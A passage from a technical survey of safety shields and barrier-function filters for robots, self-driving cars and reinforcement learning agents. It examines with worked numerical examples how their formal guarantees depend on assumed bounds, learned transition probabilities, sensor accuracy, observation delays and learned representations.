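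Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera, and the proofs hold for every value of the obstacle speed bound $V$. Any mistake about obstacle speed is therefore in the value entered for a particular building. Mitsch and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds when the robot knows that only slow obstacles are around, which makes it more efficient but adds the assumption that no fast obstacle will appear.

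Passive safety would allow the robot to stop right in front of a moving forklift. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop. That room adds $V^2/(2b_o) + \tau V$ to the required distance, where $b_o$ is the obstacle's least braking power and $\tau$ its longest reaction time. If $b_o$ is 2 m/s² and $\tau$ is half a second, the required distance, ignoring the robot's own reaction time, is 3.8 metres for an obstacle at 1.5 m/s and 6.3 metres at 2.5 m/s. The same error in $V$ leaves the robot 2.5 metres short instead of 1, because the stronger property depends on more assumptions about the obstacle.

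### Where the numbers come from

Physical limits make the most reliable bounds. A pipe's width limits its flow at a given pressure, although the designers of the tank would still have to know the highest pressure. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) bounds how fast the disturbance can change, based on prior knowledge, physical limits on rates of change or earlier measurements. An estimator then tracks the current disturbance with a certified margin of error, so the filter only has to guard against values within that margin of the estimate. But an abrupt gust can violate the bound on the rate of change even if the wind is weak.

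Physical limits are of little use for other drivers. An oncoming car is physically able to swerve across the road at any moment, and a shield that allowed for this would never let a car pass another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules for self-driving cars, assumes reasonable worst cases instead. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains its rule for following another car. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum distance is

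$$v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake,min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake,max}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car may take up to $\rho$ seconds to respond and accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ in the meantime, and it then brakes comfortably at $a_{\text{brake,min}}$. The front car's emergency braking is at most $a_{\text{brake,max}}$, and this is the bound on the other driver.

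The resulting guarantee in *Vision Zero* (2019) is that accidents caused by driving decisions could be eliminated if all agents comply with the RSS parameters. The paper also requires the rules to allow agile driving, since an overly defensive car would block traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that the parameters can be tuned to the expectations of the society where the car is deployed. Setting the bound is therefore partly a decision about how much risk is acceptable and who should answer for it. A crash can still happen if a driver brakes harder than the parameter allows, even though that driver may be at fault.

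IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard, defines a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour for automated driving. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) quote a definition of that term as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". They applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each type of situation, they used the largest value in the data as the bound. The hardest braking by a car ahead of another was 2.01 m/s² in 328 cases. For cyclists it was 2.46 m/s² in 132 cases. There were only three cases for pedestrians, which Certad and colleagues say may not be representative.

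The bounds are the recorded maxima, so the recordings can't be used to measure directly how often drivers exceed them. If the 328 cases were independent and the next one came from the same traffic, it would have a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the previous maximum. A car that follows others fifty times a day would then encounter braking harder than that maximum about once a week. The real rate could well differ, because the same vehicles can appear in several cases and traffic differs between roads.

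The minimum distance in the RSS formula depends heavily on the assumed maximum braking of the front car. Suppose both cars drive at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and the rear car has a response time of one second, an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². With the campus maximum of 2.01 m/s² for the front car, the minimum distance is about 30 metres. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², a plausible emergency stop on a dry road, the minimum distance is about 67 metres. A rear car following at 30 metres would then hit the front car if it braked only comfortably. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², it would need only about 19 metres and would stop in time. Braking harder than the proof assumes can therefore prevent a collision when the front car exceeds its assumed maximum, but the proof does not guarantee this.

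*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) sets an explicit threshold rate per hour of driving, estimates how often each kind of scenario occurs, and looks for the parameter range that traffic falls outside at exactly that rate. A bound chosen this way comes with an expected violation rate. If the threshold were once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars each driven for an hour a day would average one violation a day.

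Bounds estimated from recent behaviour can be less conservative, but they depend more on the data. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, infers braking and acceleration limits from road users' past trajectories, partly to avoid overly conservative values. If those trajectories contain no emergency stop, the inferred braking limit can be too low to cover one. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) derives the disturbance bound from a conformal bound on estimation error, a statistical method that needs its own assumptions.

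A direct way to check an assumed set of disturbances is to compare it with disturbances measured later. *Staying on Spec* (2026) did this for a maritime system. In two of 60 trials in waves (3.3 per cent), disturbances fell outside the set used to compute where the vessel could go. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 11.5 per cent. *Staying on Spec* notes that a disturbance outside the assumed set does not necessarily take the vessel outside the computed region, because that region reflects worst-case behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but a theorem that requires every disturbance to stay in the set would not have applied to those two trials.

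### Losing the guarantee at once or by degrees

Violating a bound doesn't always cause an accident, and the damage can grow gradually with the size of the violation. If the obstacle in the robot example moves at 1.6 m/s instead of the assumed 1.5, the robot has slowed to about 0.12 m/s when they touch, compared with 0.7 m/s if the obstacle moves at 2.5 m/s. The theorem on passive safety applies in neither case, because both obstacles exceed the assumed speed, so anyone who wants to rely on the difference has to calculate it separately.

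A harmless excess of inflow can permanently end the shield's protection of the tank. Suppose the valve opens at 50 litres and 2.5 litres flow in each second, with no outflow. After two seconds the level is 55 litres, and the whole-litre reading has risen by three in the last second, from 52 to 55. The tank is in no danger, but such a rise contradicts the model, so the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action from then on. Even if the inflow returns to normal a second later, the agent could open the valve at 99 litres.

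A bound on the disturbance at each moment does not account for how long it lasts. If 2.5 litres flow into the tank in one second and 2 litres in each of the next two, the level rises from 93 to 99.5 litres and nothing overflows. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) therefore assumes that the disturbance's total effort over time stays below a budget. For each state, it computes the least total effort that could cause a failure while a fixed fallback controller is running, and the filter switches to this controller when that effort falls to the budget or below. To cause a failure after the switch, a disturbance would need a total effort of at least the budget, which the assumption rules out.

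In a simulation of a moving object that had to stay on one side of a line, brief disturbances exceeded the limits that two reachability filters had assumed, and both filters allowed collisions, while the filter with a budget allowed none. The disturbances broke the limits on each moment but stayed within the budget, so the test shows how much depends on whether an assumption holds, not that a budget is safer in general. A weak wind that never stops, for example, will use up any fixed budget. So and colleagues also learn the required effort with neural networks, but they say that their guarantees apply only to the exact value.

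Input-to-state safety gives a guarantee that weakens as the disturbance grows. In the earlier example of the tank with a pump, the filter assumes that at most 0.5 litres a second seep in. If 1 litre a second seeps in, the filter lets the level approach 101 litres, and each further 0.5 litres a second raises that limit by another litre, so the overshoot is proportional to the excess seepage. Engineers can allow for this overshoot by placing the model's boundary some distance inside the real one.

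*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defined the idea for barrier functions, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots. In the version of Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, the controller adds an extra push away from the boundary. The push raises $B$ at a rate of $a^2/c$, where $a$ measures how strongly the input affects $B$ and $c$ is a constant that the designers choose. A disturbance of size at most $\delta$ can lower $B$ at a rate of at most $a\delta$. The difference $a^2/c - a\delta$ is never less than $-c\delta^2/4$, so with $\alpha(B) = B$ a system that starts in the safe set satisfies

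$$B(x) \geq -\frac{c\,\delta^2}{4}.$$

Here the possible overshoot grows with the square of the disturbance. In their example the disturbance oscillates between −3 and 3. Without the push, $B$ settles into an oscillation around 1 and falls to about −1.1 in each cycle. With it, the guaranteed lower limit is −2.25 for $c = 1$ and −0.225 for $c = 0.1$. The smaller constant gives the better limit but worsens performance, because without any disturbance $B$ would settle at 11 instead of 2, even when operating closer to the boundary may be preferable. Alan and colleagues reduce this loss by letting $c$ depend on $B$, so that the push is strong near the boundary and weak elsewhere, and they apply this to cruise control for a heavy truck.

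This gradual loss is not guaranteed in every case. Alan and colleagues place no limit on the control input, but a real pump or motor has one. If a tank's pump can remove at most 1 litre a second and 1.2 litres seep in, the tank keeps gaining 0.2 litres a second. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) likewise notes that a large enough disturbance can end the guarantee. The bound above also covers only disturbances that add to the controller's own input, such as those from an imprecise motor. A pedestrian who walks faster than expected does not act through the robot's motors, so the bound does not limit how close the robot could come to them.

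## Transition probabilities, given or learned from samples

A sound shield never lets the delivery robot cross the bridge, because one crossing in 1,000 ends in a skid. In many tasks, every useful action carries some such risk. A probabilistic shield allows these actions if the probability of a violation stays below a threshold, so designers need the transition probabilities to compute that probability.

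### A limit on each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, rate each action by the risk that remains after it. Let $r(s,a)$ be the smallest probability of ever violating the specification that any policy can achieve once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. Their "δ-shield" blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write the rule so that the shield allows $a$ if

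$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \;\leq\; \min_{a'} r(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield allows only riskless actions, whatever $\delta$ is. The robot can always turn back from the bridge without risk, so this shield still forbids crossing. An additive version, which allows a fixed amount of extra risk, would let it cross.

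Jansen and colleagues estimate transition probabilities by counting. In one of their scenarios, a service robot shares a factory floor with transporters. They record how often a transporter takes each route when the robot is in a given zone relative to it, such as near or far, and turn these frequencies into probabilities. The risk calculation is exact for the resulting model, but its accuracy beyond that model depends on the counts and on the assumption that a transporter behaves the same way throughout a zone.

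Even with the right probabilities, a limit on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. If each of 200 steps has an independent 1 per cent risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent. The value $r(s,a)$ covers the entire future, but it is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. At the next step the agent can take another risk, and the shield evaluates it without adding the previous one.

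Heck and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a risk-free action and one that fails with probability 0.1. In the third, the agent has no choice and fails with probability 0.1. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and taking two brings it to 0.271. If the limit for the whole run is 0.2, the agent may therefore take the risky action in either of the first two states but not in both. A δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both risky actions, because it keeps no record of what the agent has already done.

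The effect was large in an experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). The agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. The shield aims to limit the risk over a fixed number of future steps to 5 per cent. When this limit covered 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the riskier road and had a 40.1 per cent chance of a violation. When it covered 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and had zero chance of a violation.

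Heck and colleagues conclude that δ-shields and their variants "do not guarantee any safety" for the whole run. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) likewise write in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method of Jansen and colleagues has no formal guarantee for the policy and may violate safety in practice.

### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall set a limit $p$ on the probability of a violation over the whole run. They prove that every memoryless policy in their shielded model stays within it, both during training and afterwards, provided that the safety-relevant probabilities are correct. A policy there is memoryless if it depends only on the current state and on a second number that the shield carries from step to step. This number is the violation budget $y$, the largest probability of a violation that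 is still acceptable from the current state onwards. It starts at $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next, and the shield accepts the proposal if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \;\leq\; y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s') \geq \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the smallest violation probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. It equals 1 if the violation has already happened. The first condition stops the agent from allocating more budget, on average, than it has. The second stops it from committing to a lower violation probability than any policy can achieve. If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

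The guarantee follows from these two conditions. The expected budget never rises, so after any number of steps it is still at most $p$. Every run that has violated the specification has a budget of 1, so the probability of such runs is at most the expected budget, and therefore at most $p$.

Suppose the delivery robot has a risk budget of 1 per cent for its entire service. A skid always ends in the river, so that outcome needs a budget of 1 (100 per cent). After a successful crossing, a budget of $y$ shrinks to $(y - 0.001)/0.999$. Ten crossings have a combined risk of 0.996 per cent. An eleventh would raise this to 1.09 per cent, so the shield blocks it. A limit on an endless run therefore eventually stops deliveries. An additive shield that allowed 1 per cent of extra risk per action would let the robot cross forever. Designers who want deliveries to continue could also set a limit per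 year, but the risk would then add up over the years.

Value iteration, the usual algorithm for problems like computing $\beta$, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, $\beta$ is too low and the shield accepts budgets that no policy can stay within. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use variants that provide a certified upper bound.

The tank's shield blocks an action only if some environment within the abstraction could make it unsafe. But Heck and colleagues prove that when the probability limit applies to a whole run and lies strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which every safe shield must interfere with some agents that are already safe. Suppose that chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, that each side offers one harmless and one fatal action, and that the limit is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action on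 only one side is within the limit. When an agent on the left proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the fatal action on both sides, an agent that chooses it on both will always die. If the shield blocks it on either side, it interferes with a safe agent that would choose it only there.

A violation budget avoids this problem by requiring more information from the agent. Before the random outcome is known, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5, for example by assigning 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive only the proposed actions, so they must make this division themselves. One of their constructions starts by allowing only the safest actions and then goes through a log of past choices. It adds a choice if even the worst agent that the enlarged shield would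 allow stays within the limit. In the example, it allows whichever fatal action comes first in the log and rejects the other.

The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it could change at every step, it would allow the fatal action on the left in runs that go left and the one on the right in runs that go right, so the agent would always die.

In their power-management benchmark, with a limit of 1 per cent and an agent that ignored safety, the additive δ-shield left the violation probability at 47.9 per cent, the same as without a shield. The shield built from a log reduced it to 1.0 per cent. That shield allowed 79.2 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 77.1 per cent for a classical shield that excludes all risk, so the agent gained little freedom at this limit. These calculations assume full knowledge of the MDP.

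### Why point estimates break the threshold

If nobody knows the probabilities, the simplest solution is to use observed frequencies instead. Suppose a test team sends the robot across the bridge 1,000 times. There is a 37 per cent chance that it never skids, in which case the estimated risk is zero and the shield allows unlimited crossings under any budget.

Having more actions to choose from makes this worse. With ten equally dangerous bridges and 1,000 tests on each, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one bridge shows no skids. The calculation of $\beta$ picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. An agent seeking reward will also use any dangerous action that the shield wrongly classifies as harmless.

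### Intervals instead of estimates

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval. For each state-action pair, they run a simulator $N$ times and count how often each next state follows. If a next state follows $k$ times, they compute the Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability. The upper end is the probability at which $k$ or fewer occurrences would have a chance of $\tau/2$, and the lower end is the probability at which $k$ or more would. Whatever the true probability is, the interval misses it with a chance of at most $\tau$.

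The proof needs all the intervals to be correct at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of $\psi$ intervals is wrong is at most $\psi\tau$, however the errors are related. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has up to $100 \times 4 \times 100 = 40{,}000$ transitions. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may therefore have an error chance of only

$$\tau = \frac{0.05}{40{,}000} = 1.25 \times 10^{-6}.$$

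If a transition never occurs in 20,000 samples, the upper end $\hat P$ of its interval solves $(1-\hat P)^{20{,}000} = \tau/2$, which gives $\hat P \approx 7 \times 10^{-4}$. For a single interval at 95 per cent confidence, it would be about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, so covering all 40,000 transitions makes the upper end about four times as high. Taking 20,000 samples for each of 400 state-action pairs requires 8 million samples in total.

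The intervals define a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities can be any that lie within the intervals and sum to 1. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be this set of distributions. An imagined adversary always picks the worst distribution in the set, so $\beta$ has to satisfy

$$\beta(s) \;\geq\; \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

wherever no violation has yet happened. (For specifications that refer to past events, $s$ also includes the state of the specification automaton.) The shield applies the same worst case to the agent's budget, so the agent's proposal must be affordable under every distribution in the set.

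By the soundness theorem, if the true probabilities lie in the learned sets, every policy that complies with the shield violates the specification with probability at most $p$ in the real MDP. The "real" MDP is whatever produced the samples, possibly a simulator, as it was during sampling.

The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With $p$ at 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, there may be a 5 per cent chance that the data were misleading, in which case the theorem gives no limit. Before anyone collects the data, the theorem bounds the overall chance of a violation in one run only at about 6 per cent. If 1,000 robots use the same shield, they also share any error in its intervals. However, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.95 per cent increases the limit for an unseen transition only from about $7.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9.4 \times 10^{-4}$.

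### Transitions that never occurred in the data

Suppose that the bridge is part of a map of this size, that the model lists a skid as possible, and that none of the 20,000 test crossings produced one. The shield still has to allow for a skid rate of up to one in 1,400 crossings, so a budget of 1 per cent covers only 14 deliveries. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the team would need about 1.4 million test crossings.

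The problem is much harder if the designers don't know which transitions are possible. Every action, even waiting at the depot, might then have an unseen transition into the river. At $7 \times 10^{-4}$ per step, the worst-case risk of waiting is about 51 per cent after 1,000 steps and approaches 100 per cent as the run continues. So if the robot runs indefinitely, no shield exists for any risk limit below 1, however many samples the team collects.

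Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore add one of two assumptions. The first is that the graph is known, meaning the designers have a correct list of the transitions with non-zero probability. This is the same requirement as for a sound abstraction, so learning the probabilities does not remove it.

The second is that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so no other transition is possible. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and the confidence level above, about 14,300 samples are enough to rule out other transitions if they all lead to the same next state. With $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, it takes about 143,000.

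This test is much weaker when an action has several outcomes. If an action leads to each of two next states half the time, the lower ends of their intervals add up to only about 0.966 after 20,000 samples, so the test works only if $p_{\min}$ is above 0.034. It would be more efficient to compare $p_{\min}$ with the upper end of each unseen transition's interval, which is still about $7 \times 10^{-4}$ and holds at the same overall confidence.

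In either case, someone has to know $p_{\min}$, and people know least about rare events. Suppose the designers assume a minimum of 0.001, but the robot skids on average once in 10,000 crossings. There is then a 13.5 per cent chance that 20,000 samples contain no skid. If they contain none, the method removes the skid from the model, just as if the designers had left it out.

### What the experiments can show

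Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman, each in two variants. They compared two robust shields, one with a known graph and one with a known $p_{\min}$, against a shield built on point estimates and one that used the true probabilities. For the learned models, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. They ran each configuration with three random seeds and used 15 evaluation episodes to estimate how often the specification held.

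The robust shields met the required threshold in these tests. The shield based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell below the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed, as in a slippery version of Pacman. With more samples, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield based on the true probabilities.

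Fifteen episodes are too few to confirm a small violation probability. If all 15 are free of violations, the true probability could still be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A policy that commits a violation in 5 per cent of episodes would complete 15 episodes without one nearly half the time. Pooling three seeds gives 45 episodes and lowers the upper bound to about 6 per cent, but that bound would apply to the average over three separately trained policies. The case for the robust shields' safety therefore rests on the theorem. The experiments are better evidence of how much data the method needs and how much reward it loses.

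### Learning without a model, or while acting

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model altogether. Their budget limits the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour instead of the probability of a violation, and later costs count for less by a factor of $\gamma_c$ per step. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates as safest. If the critic's estimate is never off by more than $\Delta$, and the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough for the cost that the critic predicts, the expected cost is at most

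$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the limit, which is as much as the entire cost limit in several of the paper's tests. The theorem needs the largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure without knowing the true lowest costs. The paper lists conditions under which the error shrinks to zero, such as exact Q-learning with enough exploration, but these do not establish how large the error is at a given point in training.

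ProSh was tested in six simulated control tasks with three seeds each. In the two tasks that restrict speed, it stayed below the cost limit throughout. In the two that involve circling inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after the first few steps. It was less reliable in the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, although still safer than most of the alternatives.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues use a model but learn its probabilities while the agent trains. They assume the model's graph is known and recompute the shield periodically, by default every 1,000 episodes. Only one of their three methods for estimating the probabilities has a guarantee for a finite amount of data, and it sometimes failed to become precise enough to be useful. Their default method updates probability intervals without that guarantee.

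They also let the agent bypass the shield, so that it collects data on blocked actions too. At each step, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of picking at random from all actions. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is over 99 per cent. The shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, so even perfect estimates would not give it a guarantee for the whole run.

The adaptive shield can still make the agent much safer in practice. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the final policy in a task near a gravity well was unsafe in 4.0 per cent of episodes with the shield and 99.2 per cent without one. In an aircraft task, however, the shielded policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the shield's 5 per cent target. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues explain that the agent visits its first workable route so often that the intervals there become narrow. The route then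 looks safer than alternatives with little data, and the shield keeps the agent on it even if one of those alternatives is safer.

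## Sensing, labelling and timing

Even if its model has the right transitions and probabilities, a shield needs correct information about the system's current state. The first step of the tank's proof assumes that the shield reads the true label $f(s_i)$. If the gauge reports a different label, the game state in the shield's memory may no longer match the real tank, and the guarantee is lost.

Suppose the gauge reads 5 litres low. When the tank holds 97 litres and the valve is closed and free to move, the shield receives a reading of 92 and lets the agent open the valve. Three seconds of full inflow would add 6 litres, so the tank overflows.

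A false reading can also make the shield force an unsafe action. Suppose the gauge sticks at 3 litres while the valve is open. The shield keeps an open valve open below 4 litres, so if 1.5 litres flow in and 0.5 flow out each second, the tank overflows after 97 seconds. An agent with a second sensor might try to close the valve, but the shield would overrule it at every step. The constant reading is consistent with the abstraction, since an inflow and an outflow of 1 litre a second would hold the level at 3 litres.

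If the designers know the gauge's largest error, they can allow for it. With an error of up to 2 litres either way, the shield can let the valve open only at readings up to 91 instead of 93, and close only at readings of at least 6 instead of 4.

### Acting on a set of possible states

A more general method tracks every state that fits the observations so far. The usual model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds to an MDP the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observing $z$ in state $s$. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields on the "belief support", the set $B$ of states that the system could be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

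$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

A set of states is winning if some policy that uses only observations avoids every violation, whichever state in the set is the real one. The shield allows an action if every observation that could follow leads to a winning set.

The set is winning only if some action is safe in every state it contains, even when each state is winning on its own. Suppose the tank's gauge only reports that the level is "abnormal", which could mean 1 litre or 95, and the valve is closed and free to move. At 1 litre the valve must open, and at 95 it must stay closed. Both states are winning, but no action is safe in both, so the set is not winning. The computation can also become very large, because $n$ states form $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets.

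As in the tank's game, the designers need to know all possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model may again contain extra transitions but must not omit any. Carr and colleagues reverse this in one sentence, but their formal definition is clear. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model's transitions have to match the real ones exactly, since an extra transition could give the model a route to the goal that doesn't exist in reality.

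The theorems also assume that the observation model is correct. If a sensor produces a reading that the model rules out for the real state, the update deletes that state from the set. Later updates include only successors of the remaining states, so they may never recover the real state, even if later readings are accurate.

### A verified racing car and its LiDAR

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) encountered such readings with a small autonomous racing car. The car had no shield. A neural network steered it through hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. The observation model used the car's position and heading to calculate the distance the LiDAR should measure along each ray.

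The researchers trained 12 networks that used 21 rays each. A verification tool proved that seven of them would keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls during a seven-second run. The tool crashed or did not finish in time on the other five, so it did not establish whether they were safe.

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When such a surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR reports no obstacle in that direction, so a wall appears to have a gap. Ivanov and colleagues ran each network on the car ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table groups the verified networks by training algorithm, DDPG or TD3.

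| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five without a completed proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified network crashed in all ten runs with the hallway's reflective surfaces uncovered, while two networks without a proof were safe in eight of ten. With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 91 per cent of runs and those without a proof in 90 per cent. This gives little support to Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the covered runs, that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. The covered runs are better evidence that the observation model was fairly accurate without reflections.

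The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near a corner, which left one verified network safe in only 24 per cent of runs. They could not train a network that coped with such faults. A later study, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise. Modelling the sensor was also the main difficulty in the original proof. Checking the neural network took only about 10 per cent of the verification time, and the tool could handle about 40 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays.

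### Readings and commands that arrive late

An accurate but old reading can mislead a shield. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that outdated measurements or delayed actuation can cause violations even when a controller normally performs acceptably.

The length of the control period also matters, because the theorem is stated in terms of steps, not seconds. If an overloaded computer takes 1.5 seconds for each step, three steps with the valve open can add 9 litres instead of 6. Opening the valve at 93 litres would then make the tank overflow.

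Now suppose each step lasts one second, but the gauge's readings arrive two seconds late. While the valve is open, up to 4 litres could have flowed in since the reading was taken. A shield that ignores the delay lets an open valve stay open at readings up to 97 litres, but at a reading of 97 the real level could already be 101.

To allow for the delay, the shield has to change two of its four thresholds:

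- **Keeping the valve open:** the highest reading falls from 97 to 93 litres, because 4 litres may have arrived unseen and another 2 may arrive in the next second.
- **Keeping the valve closed:** the lowest reading rises from 2 to 4 litres, because up to 2 litres may have drained out unseen.
- **Opening the valve:** the limit stays at 93 litres. The valve has already been closed for at least three seconds, so no water has flowed in since the reading.
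- **Closing the valve:** the limit stays at 4 litres. The valve has been open since the reading, so the level can't have fallen.

The shield can use these thresholds only if it stores the valve's recent settings. Otherwise, it would also have to allow for 4 unseen litres before opening the valve, which would lower that limit to 89.

A delay in carrying out commands has a similar effect. If the valve also responds one second late, the shield can no longer affect the next second of inflow. The highest reading at which it can keep the valve open then falls to 91 litres.

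Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, 2023) compute shields for a known worst-case observation delay of $\delta$ steps. The shield stores the last observed state and the $\delta$ actions taken since, which together determine the possible current states. It then allows only actions after which safety can still be maintained under the same delay. The computation can grow exponentially with the delay. To limit this growth, the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards states from which the shorter delay already makes safety impossible.

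In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. It collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps without delay and 26.8 with a three-step delay, while the shield's interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0. In a driving simulator with half-second steps, the shields prevented every collision in the tests with another car. Computing the shield for a three-step delay in that scenario took 167 seconds. In the tests with pedestrians, errors from rounding continuous values sometimes left the shield with no allowed action, but no violation followed.

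Each of these shields was designed for the delay it faced. Cano Córdoba and colleagues did not test a shield that ignores delay, so their experiments show the drawbacks of handling a delay but not how often ignoring one causes an accident. Their pedestrian model, which assumes that a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step, gives an idea of the danger. After a three-step delay, the pedestrian could be 3 metres closer than reported. That is a large error, because the specification prohibits driving faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

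Keeping farther from danger does not always make up for delayed observations. *Towards Responsible AI* proves that for any delay there are games in which a state is arbitrarily many steps from danger, yet no shield with that delay can guarantee safety from that state. In these games the environment makes a choice that the shield observes too late, and the action that is safe after one choice is fatal after the other. If the environment has only one possible response in every state, a shield with enough memory can calculate the present state from an old one, so delay does no harm even close to danger.

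### Filters that read a learned representation

Robots that work from camera images often have no explicit list of states to track. Instead, a neural network called an encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers called the latent, which the safety filter uses to make its decision. The encoder replaces the hand-written labelling function, but nobody has specified which facts it must preserve.

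In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) describe a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs started with the same pole state but different cart positions and speeds. The latents and control inputs were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No filter or monitor that receives only the latents and inputs could distinguish these runs. The model of the latent dynamics can still be perfectly accurate, because the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position.

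A guarantee about the latent can still carry over to the real system if the missing information has a limited effect on safety. Let $h(x)$ be the real safety margin in state $x$, which is negative when the state is unsafe, and let $\phi(z)$ be the barrier function that the filter uses on the latent $z$. Mootz and colleagues prove that, from a suitable starting state,

$$h(x(t)) \;\geq\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\right).$$

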